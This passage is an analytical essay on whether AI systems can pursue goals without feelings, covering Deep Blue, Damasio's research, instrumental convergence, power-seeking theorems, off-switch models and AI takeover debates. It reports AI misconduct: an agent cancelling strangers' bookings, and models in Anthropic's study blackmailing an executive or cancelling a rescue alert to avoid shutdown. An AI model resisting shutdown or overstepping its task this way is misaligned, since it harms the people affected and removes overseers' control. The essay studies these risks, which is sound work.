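A language-model agent can do the same outside a game. When the gym class was full, the agent cancelled other people's bookings to get its user in. Someone who treated it as wanting a place in that class would have expected it to try something else, though perhaps not that. But this case can't settle whether wanting requires feeling, because researchers have found internal states in language models that work somewhat like emotions. Chorost could say that if the agent really wants something, perhaps it also feels something. That would be much harder to say about a 1990s chess computer.

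### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Eight years earlier he had told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him.

Deep Blue chose a move by search and evaluation. It looked at the moves it could make, the replies its opponent could make, its own answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line, it gave the position a score for such things as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. For a search of just one move and one reply, the rule is

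value of a move = the lowest score among the opponent's replies

and the program plays the move with the highest value. Suppose it can capture a bishop, after which the opponent's two possible replies lead to scores of +3 and −5. Or it can push a pawn to a square where the opponent can take it, after which the replies lead to +1 and +2. The capture is worth −5 and the pawn push +1, so the program offers the pawn and leaves the bishop alone. A spectator might call this cunning, or admire its self-control, but the program has only compared −5 with +1.

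Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the 1997 machine usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead, and in some positions 20 pairs or more. It examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, give a speed of two billion positions a second in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which is far too high. *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the 1997 match and a sustained peak of 330 million. Yudkowsky and Soares also undersell the machine's scoring of positions by calling it "dumb". The engineers say it used about 8,000 features.

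Neither slip weakens their argument. They point out that programmers understood every part of Deep Blue's code, so we can be sure that it didn't enjoy chess or want to prove itself the best. A young player who lost those motives would probably stop improving, but Deep Blue played well without them because its method didn't depend on them. In their view, anyone who can find moves that look devious can play them, and a machine can find them by brute force.

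### What Kasparov saw in the machine

Kasparov had first sensed something like a mind in the machine a year earlier, in a match that he won. In the opening game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov calls this "a wonderful and extremely human move", the kind he might have made himself to break up his opponent's pawns. He later learned that the computer had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its calculation the move sacrificed nothing. He then won the match partly by avoiding positions that gave the machine a concrete goal. Treating Deep Blue as something with goals helped him beat it, although it had no feelings about them.

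In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a quick advantage for a better long-term position. Kasparov wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that this showed "a very human sense of danger". Deep Blue later made a mistake that would have let him draw, but he resigned because he trusted the machine not to have missed anything.

The first game may have contributed to this. Deep Blue was losing and had been calculating how to hold out for as long as possible, which we would call stubbornness in a person. Then it played a terrible move. Campbell told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made the machine choose at random, and that Kasparov's team had reportedly stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so missed his draw. Kasparov's aide, speaking for him, called the idea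 that the random move had affected him ridiculous. The aide said Kasparov was shaken because Deep Blue avoided a trap in the second game that he expected any computer to fall for.

Dennett pointed out in 1971 that predictions from the intentional stance assume the system is well designed for its goal, and that they fail when it isn't. Kasparov's resignation illustrates this weakness, whoever is right about his nerves. Nobody could have foreseen the random move by asking what a rational player would do, because a fault in the program caused it.

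The method can also mislead us about a system's goal. While keys were scarce, the key-collecting agent would have seemed to want to open chests. So we can't infer from successful predictions in familiar conditions what a system will pursue in unfamiliar ones, or what it feels.

Chorost's own example of such a program was AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which had just beaten one of the world's best players. He observes that it felt no pleasure in winning and could not say that it would rather play chess today. I see no reason to doubt that, but AlphaGo still beat an opponent who was trying hard to stop it from winning. A program's inability to choose a different goal would do little to protect people who got in the way of the one it had.

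Chorost could fairly reply that both programs were harmless. Deep Blue could only choose legal chess moves, and it could not have threatened Kasparov or cut the power to his hotel. This important limit came from the program's available actions and its knowledge of the world, and feelings would not have changed either. Chorost also wrote that computers operate in a very simple environment, with no threats and no rewards. That described computers better in 2016 than it does now, when developers train agents by reward and let them act on real websites.

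Years after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better.

### Damasio's patients and the card game

Even if a machine can pursue a goal without feeling, perhaps it cannot do so competently in a world less tidy than a chessboard. According to Epoché Magazine (2023), concern for our future forces us to understand the world correctly, while a computer does not care and so is not intelligent. The best evidence for something like this comes from neurology.

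In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery that removed it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about other people's problems, but he felt very little. He could not keep a job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested one, the patient agreed at once. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings, such as a sinking stomach at the thought of a bad option, normally steer people away from poor choices before they have reasoned about them.

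Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested this with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. In two decks, every card pays $100, but the penalties come to $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the penalties come to $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players usually start with the decks that pay more and gradually move to the safer ones. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, like Elliot's, kept going back to the losing decks.

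In a 1997 experiment, the researchers also measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a losing deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never sweated before reaching for one. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. This is the most striking result for Damasio, because those three patients apparently had the knowledge they needed but didn't act on it.

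Later studies weakened this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more detailed questions and found that healthy players who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Their sweaty palms might then have accompanied this knowledge without guiding their choices. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the losing decks in the original game look best at first, because the heavy penalties come later, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with this kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may have been giving up an early preference, which is a narrower problem than being unable to decide without emotion.

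Emotion makes people choose worse in some gambles. Baba Shiv, Damasio and others offered people 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win and nothing for a loss. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 per cent of the rounds, while healthy people bet in about 58 per cent and ended up with less money. The healthy players grew more cautious after a loss, although one toss does not affect the next.

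Even if Damasio is right about people, a system built without feelings would not necessarily have the same trouble as his patients. Their brains evolved to use feelings in making decisions, and disease or surgery damaged the part that does so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting the same trouble in a machine to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood, as a human arm would. A short program could learn the Iowa game by keeping a running average for each deck, trying each one now and then, and otherwise choosing the deck with the highest average. The averages would approach a loss of $25 a card for the bad decks and a gain of $25 a card for the good ones.

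Damasio's idea has more force in ordinary life, where there are far more options than four decks of cards. Nobody can examine every possible appointment, investment or sentence, so any competent agent needs a way to pick out a few options worth considering and a way to decide when to stop looking. In people, that may well be emotion. Deep Blue used scores for positions and a time limit, and a language model uses whatever training has built into its weights. If we call all of these emotions because they serve the same function, then machines already have the emotions that competent choice requires, and we can't count on a lack of emotion to protect us from them.

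### What moral responsibility may require

A system that wants something only in the behavioural sense can still be dangerous, provided that it is capable and has the means to act. It would treat a person in its way the same whether or not it longed for the outcome. Blame is a separate question, and in *Moral Zombies* (2021) the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. She describes a moral zombie as a being that behaves as a moral person would but has no experience. She thinks it could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires some experience of pain. In her view, its values would be items on a list, each with a number for its importance, and it could not act for moral reasons because it would not really value anything.

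Some philosophers would not accept that responsibility depends on experience. We hold companies responsible for what they do, though a company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. Véliz could answer that the staff are the ones who understand the harm. If she is right, a machine that deliberately poisoned a town's water to meet a production target would be no guiltier than the smallpox virus. I find her view plausible, but it depends on the claim that machines feel nothing, which is easier to make about Deep Blue than about a language model.

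## The argument from indifference, premise by premise

We can ask whether a machine is likely to do serious harm without settling whether it could be guilty. The best-known argument that one might do such harm requires only that the machine want things in the behavioural sense, without feeling. The argument's main idea is older than any machine it could apply to. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), wrote that people who use a machine they cannot easily interfere with once it is running need to make certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell repeats this advice in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016).

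Bostrom gave the standard example in 2003. He imagined a superintelligent machine, one far better than any person at nearly every kind of thinking, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, similarly suggested that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computers.

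In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the argument's best-known line, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

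Bostrom never set the argument out carefully step by step, as the philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. It needs five premises:

1. The system pursues an objective.
2. That objective need not include human welfare.
3. Resources, continued operation and the removal of obstacles help with many different objectives.
4. When a highly capable system pursues these means, it comes into conflict with human interests.
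5. Nothing strong enough prevents it.

If all five premises are true, the system seriously harms people without ever hating them. The first two premises are fairly secure, and so is a modest version of the third. Most of the dispute is over whether a very capable system would have enough reason to hurt people, and whether its makers could stop it.

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered a shorter version of the argument that Yudkowsky had put to him. He agreed that a paperclip machine could hurt people without hating them, but saw no reason to expect AI systems to gain capability very rapidly. One of his readers gave each of Yudkowsky's four claims even odds, multiplied them to get about a 6 per cent chance that all four were true, and concluded, "We've probably got nothing to worry about." The multiplication is right only if the claims are independent. Even if the figure is right, 6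 per cent is a high risk when the possible harm is severe, as it would be for a plane crash.

### Three routes to harm

Suppose a system has the objective of producing as much aluminium as possible. It could harm people in three ways:

- **Side effect.** Fumes from its smelters poison the pasture nearby. The system gains nothing from the poisoning and would switch to a cleaner process if that were just as cheap.
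- **Use of what people need.** Smelting takes a great deal of electricity, so the system buys or seizes the supply that a city's hospitals depend on.
- **Removal of an obstacle.** Engineers plan to shut the smelters down, so the system locks them out of the control room, or does something worse.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes an extreme case of the second route. People would probably lose farmland, water and electricity long before a machine had any use for the material in their bodies.

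Obstacle removal is the hardest case to distinguish from enmity. Indifferent settlers lose interest in people who move off the land, but a system that treats the engineers as an obstacle may pursue them if they could come back with another way to shut it down. To tell the difference, an observer would have to see whether the system left the engineers alone once they could no longer interfere, which a malicious system would not do.

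### Having an objective

Gallow questions the first premise, arguing that a machine might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to, just as most technology does its job without desires. This may well be right if wanting means longing, but a machine can pursue an outcome without longing for it, as Deep Blue did.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, doubted in 2019 that any machine could find new ways to reach an objective outside games and simulations. He said developers trained AI systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to any objective. That was true of most systems then, but not of the agents companies now sell. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that a user gives such an agent an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and software carries out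 the plan and revises it as results come in. He expects companies to build more of these agents because one that can complete a complicated job can replace paid labour.

It is also unclear which objective a trained system has, since a finished model need not pursue the reward that developers used to train it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Alexander Turner, whose work on power-seeking comes up below, has argued this himself. So we can't infer what a system will aim at from how it was scored in training. This makes the system harder to predict, but it doesn't mean that the system has no aims.

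### Any goal with any intelligence

The second premise rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where we can't infer a point's position on one axis from its position on the other. In Gallow's examples, an AI could be as intelligent as we like and want only to dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

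The best-known critics of the argument more or less agree. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complains that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador likewise argued in Scientific American that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and Zador and LeCun think the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

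Pinker, Zador and LeCun all meant this to be reassuring. But if intelligence brings no wish to dominate people, it brings no wish to protect them either, and the second premise depends on that. They disagree instead with the next step, in which a system acquires something like a drive for power as a means to some other goal.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the orthogonality thesis. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outperformed people at everything would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether its goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower, instrumental intelligence that finds means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reject the goal of making paperclips.

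A system might reflect on its goal and give it up, but the danger doesn't seem to depend on that kind of reflection. A system that could plan, persuade people and break into computers better than anyone else would be dangerous even if it were hopeless at moral philosophy. A system could also reflect on its goal and keep it, just as a swindler can understand a lecture on ethics and go on swindling.

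A more important limit is that the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Developers don't choose goals at random. As Gallow says, a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want. Caplan thinks "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He does think AI systems have a real chance of being dangerous, but only because governments will deliberately make some of them dangerous.

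In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes putting human welfare directly into a machine's objective by giving it the final goal of loving humanity, in the sense of caring about people for their own sakes. He wants to avoid failures like the one where a machine with the goal of making people happy puts electrodes in their brains and leaves them in a permanent stupor. As it became more intelligent, a machine with his goal would study what love involves and treat people better as a result. But Prinzing sets aside the problem of getting a concept like love into a machine in the first place, which is much of the difficulty. Even a goal as simple as opening chests can be learned wrongly, as it was by the agent that learned to collect keys instead.

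### The coffee robot

The third premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same means. LeCun and Russell argued about it on Facebook in 2019, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the model contained no hatred, "no desire for power, no built-in emotions."

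Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the human has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching the robot off. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 0.999, and pressing the button has a value of 1, so the robot presses it for a gain of only 0.001. If there is a penalty of 0.01 for harming the human, pressing is worth 0.99, and the robot leaves him alone. But the penalty protects him only while he is unlikely to interfere. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 5 per cent, leaving him alone is worth 0.95, and the robot presses the button despite the penalty.

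Zador denied that killing people would be the best plan in any realistic case, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He argued that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that we should also try to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Both seem to be right. Zador gives good reasons to doubt that a machine would kill people who got in its way, but his alternative leaves people unable to control it.

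LeCun pointed out that a coffee robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This limits the third premise, but only for goals that can be finished. A goal like "as many paperclips as possible" never is, and even a coffee robot has some time to cause trouble before it delivers the coffee.

LeCun also thought that goals adopted as means are much weaker drives than goals built in from the start. The strength of a drive doesn't matter in Russell's model, because the robot will press the button for any gain, however small. Trained systems may be less single-minded, and LeCun could well be right about them.

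### Counting the outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the intuition behind instrumental convergence into a theorem. We can work out the main idea by hand. Suppose that shutdown leaves a system with one possible final outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three. We don't know what the system values, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, as if spinning the same wheel four times. Each outcome is then equally likely to get the highest value. Shutdown is best in one case out of four, and staying on is best in the other three. With *n* outcomes available only to a running system,

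chance that staying on is best = *n* / (*n* + 1)

so with 99 such outcomes it is best in 99 cases out of 100. The calculation doesn't give the system any wish to live. Whatever it values most is usually something it can reach only while it is running.

Turner and colleagues' argument works without the wheel. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to one of the other outcomes in 18, so staying on is best three times as often. The paper extends this reshuffling to much larger environments. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then among the reshuffled versions of any goal, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

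Their example is the video game Pac-Man. In one position, moving left would run the player into a ghost and end the game, while the other directions leave thousands of further states within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to go left, although few of them resemble the real scoring system.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. The version that covers shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over the very long run, so a delay does not lower that average. The most important assumption here is that every reshuffled goal counts equally.

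Developers, however, train for particular goals. Suppose all the values on the wheel lie between 0 and 1, and training reliably adds 1 to the value of shutting down on request. Shutdown then has the highest value, whether staying on offers three outcomes or 99. The figure of 3 in 4 reflects our ignorance of a system's goal, and it should change once we know something about how developers trained the system.

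Even under the theorem's assumptions, the best choice isn't always the one that brings more power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their counterexample works like a fork in a road. One branch leads to three destinations, and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first branch gives the traveller more power because it keeps all three destinations open, but it is the better choice only if he wants the one that the second branch doesn't reach, which happens in one case out of three.

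Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, or shown when a system that does so will take power away from others. Later work has tried to bring the theory closer to real machines. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, extends it from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. According to *The Veto Variable*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have also argued that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if its goal is one of those that fit its training. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

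Turner, writing as TurnTrout, also reviewed the Facebook exchange in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He complains that nobody in it saw the question they should have been arguing about: given what we believe about a system's goal and surroundings, how probable is it that seeking power is the best plan, or that the system will learn to seek power? Russell had shown that a machine could have reason to disable people, and Zador that it might have better options, but neither had shown how probable these cases were.

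### How much convergence can predict

The most useful criticism of the third premise is that Bostrom conflated the claim that power would help an agent who had it with the claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue power. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he doesn't plan to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an empire first.

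Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires he draws at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. He finds that when there are more options, or when one choice leads to others, she leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

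The last of these is close to what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow denies that it amounts to a tendency to survive or gather resources. A disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its life than by prolonging it. He concludes that the tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, and that we need less speculation and more careful empirical work to find out how dangerous these systems are.

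Tarsney is more sympathetic. He thinks power is useful for most goals, and he shows this without the theorems' assumption that the agent maximises a stream of rewards. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether a shipping fleet or a television network gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to move grain or win an election. If we don't know the agent's goal, we can't use power to predict its choice. This difficulty shrinks as an option comes closer to absolute power, because an agent that controlled everything could do both. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting what systems that might take over completely would do, and rather little use for predicting what ordinary ones would do.

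Other philosophers have attacked particular parts of the thesis. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for something to "promote" a goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent must protect its goals from change. They argue that once an agent has dropped a goal, it is no longer failing to pursue a goal that it has.

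This last dispute matters in practice because a system that protects its goals from change will resist correction. Gallow does find some tendency to preserve desires, at least when we know nothing about them. But none of these criticisms undermines the modest claim that a system with a long, unfinished task will often do better at it if it stays switched on and has more resources.

### Why an indifferent system might not leave people alone

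A system can stay on and gather resources without hurting anybody. Gallow sees no reason to assume that whatever gives a machine power must take power from people. A machine that calculates digits of π might buy its electricity. Even if it became powerful enough to take any resource, it could use the rest of the solar system and might have no reason to interfere with people on Earth.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to human beings could still destroy them. Living things contain energy that the machine could burn. If it preferred solar energy, it might surround the Sun with collectors, and everything on Earth would freeze. It could also do both, whenever the energy in living things was worth the effort of extracting it. People are also a possible threat, because anyone who has built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks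 it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them all forever.

When someone replied that humans haven't wiped out cows, Soares pointed to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a takeover by AI could kill billions of people, but he put the chance at about 50 per cent rather than 99. He argued that a machine that cared about people even slightly would spare them, because it would gain so little by killing them. He guessed that a machine with access to the resources of space would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable while it built its industry might delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is roughly $100 a year, and people already spend far more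 than that on protecting species they will never see.

If sparing humanity would reduce everything a system could achieve by a billionth, the system need only value humanity's survival at slightly more than a billionth of that total to spare it. That is much less concern than the dam builder needed, who had to give each villager a weight of only 0.001 to leave the valley dry.

But when there is almost nothing to gain from killing people, a very slight preference for their absence would also be enough to decide whether they live. Christiano listed this among the ways a takeover could end badly. So hostility matters more as a system becomes more powerful. An indifferent builder may flood a valley if it is the only one available, but a machine with a galaxy to use might need something closer to malice before it set out to destroy the Earth.

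Trade might protect people for a while, because they would have knowledge or labour to offer. Soares expects this to last only until the machine can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. On the threat from rivals, another participant in the discussion said that a machine civilisation could post several superintelligent guards beside every person using very little of its resources.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power but don't usually destroy their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. The comparison is only mildly comforting, because states also fear retaliation, and a machine that nobody could threaten would lack that reason for restraint.

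Soares accepted much of this but thought it changed the subject. He had asked what a completely indifferent machine would do, and Christiano was arguing that complete indifference is unlikely. They do disagree about that likelihood. Christiano expects trained systems to have messy preferences that include some concern for their makers. Soares thinks that getting a machine to care about people even a little, in a way that survives great increases in its ability, is nearly as hard as solving alignment entirely. A machine that cared about creatures rather like us might replace us with an improved version. Nobody has settled this by argument, and experiments on existing systems seem a better way to investigate it.

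Christiano's reply also applies best to a machine that has already won control, because only such a machine would lose very little by sparing people. One that is still fighting for control, against people or other machines, might gain a great deal from moving a few days sooner, making threats or killing those who resist. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The dangerous stage may therefore come before a system has secured control, when it can already do great damage but would still lose a lot by sparing people.

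### Brakes and off switches

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that people would build safeguards. He compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would be stupid enough to build. Designers would put terms into a machine's objective that forbid it to hurt anyone, and add more as problems came up, as societies do with laws. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to stop the first. He claimed that the second would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to see why a specialised defender should always beat a general attacker that can choose where to strike.

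Pinker likewise expected engineers to build in safeguards, with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters. In 2015 he also thought AI was progressing so slowly that there would be plenty of time to learn from mistakes. Progress has been faster than he expected. In 2016 Caplan wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Safeguards have to keep pace with the systems people build, even though this progress doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right to expect a sudden leap.

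Russell thought that LeCun had undermined his own case. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to choose what people saw by maximising clicks, and had stopped when the harmful effects became clear. Russell saw this as an example of a company putting the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the problem and fixed it.

The example supports both of them up to a point. Clever people do choose bad objectives, and they can correct those objectives when the system has no means or reason to resist. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can also fail to keep a system within bounds. But the fifth premise requires a failure that nobody can repair, and neither example shows a failure of that kind.

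LeCun insisted that a threat to all of humanity would have to be designed as one. Russell replied with the example of oil companies. Nobody designed them to endanger the climate, but some foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep selling fuel. They harmed people as a side effect of pursuing profit, then resisted correction because it would have cost them money. But companies consist of human beings, so the example shows only that a fixed objective can be hard to correct, and is weak evidence about whether a machine would behave the same way.

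Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the people it works for and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, and a person who knows more than the robot presses it only when the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to let people switch it off, even without fear of punishment or affection for its owner.

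This works only as long as the robot has something to learn from the person. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing from the switch. If the person presses at random half the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 2, and the robot does better by disabling it. Russell therefore proposes that the machine should never become completely certain about human values. But it would also have to believe that people usually know when to stop it, and a machine that understood the world much better than they did might have good reason to doubt that.

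Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to sum up the exchange while it was going on. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity was at stake. He also worried that no off switch would stop somebody from releasing a dangerous machine out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power, even if researchers learn to build safe ones.

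## Harm by AI systems where no hostility was found

Nobody can test the argument from indifference on a superintelligence, because none exists, but simpler machines have harmed people for decades. In some cases, a machine with no objective of its own had a defect. In others, a system did what its designers asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. More recently, agents have crossed boundaries because doing so helped them with a task. These agents most resemble the machine in the argument, though the older cases harmed more people.

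### A defective machine and a poor measure

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software for its safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died of their injuries. After one overdose, the manufacturer told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, traced two of the accidents to a timing fault. If the operator corrected a typing mistake quickly, the program could miss part of the correction and fire a very strong beam without the equipment that should have spread it out. Earlier models had separate hardware that would have blocked the beam.

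The Therac-25, like the thermostat, had no objective in the sense used here. It harmed patients much as the smallpox virus did, but in this case people were to blame.

American health systems give some people with complicated illnesses more nurses' time and more appointments. To find these patients, many hospitals bought software whose objective was to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital to examine one such program, which predicted costs well.

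The program didn't use race, and it predicted costs with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This means about 29 of every 100 places had gone to white patients who were healthier than the Black patients left out.

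The program harmed the patients who missed out on extra care, but we don't know how many. According to industry estimates that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, hospitals and insurers applied programs of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, but most of those people would not have qualified for extra care on any measure.

A racist administrator could have produced the same list of patients, so nobody could tell from the list alone whether hostility was behind it. The repair was more informative. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a measure that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the disparity by 84 per cent, measured in untreated differences in illness between patients with equal scores. The program had no means or motive to resist the change. LeCun expected people to notice and fix mistaken objectives, as happened here, although outsiders had to find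 this one.

### Blackmail in an invented company

An agent that understands its situation might do more to protect its objective. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model's goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness, a goal the company was about to abandon. The model could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

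Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Many models wrote that blackmail was unethical, but then wrote that they would soon be shut down and that using Johnson's secret was their best chance of preventing it. Some wrote that they were serving the company. Johnson is an obstacle in this reasoning, and none of it depends on disliking him.

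The researchers also varied the scenario. Many models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but their goal no longer conflicted with the company's. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, the blackmail almost disappeared. Johnson was still having his affair, so a model that simply wanted to hurt him could still have exposed it.

In the most extreme version, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. More than half of the models would cancel it. The researchers called this setting extremely contrived and acknowledged that the others were artificial too. They deliberately closed off harmless ways for the model to reach its goal, and they put the evidence of the affair in front of it, so it might have treated the affair as a hint about how the story should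 continue. They knew of no case of a model behaving this way in ordinary use.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI scheming more generally. They compared it with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They said that experiments often lacked proper controls and that researchers were too quick to describe results in terms of beliefs and desires. The blackmail study did have a control, so its evidence about motive is better than an anecdote. The study is much weaker evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone, because the researchers had searched for a situation in which it would.

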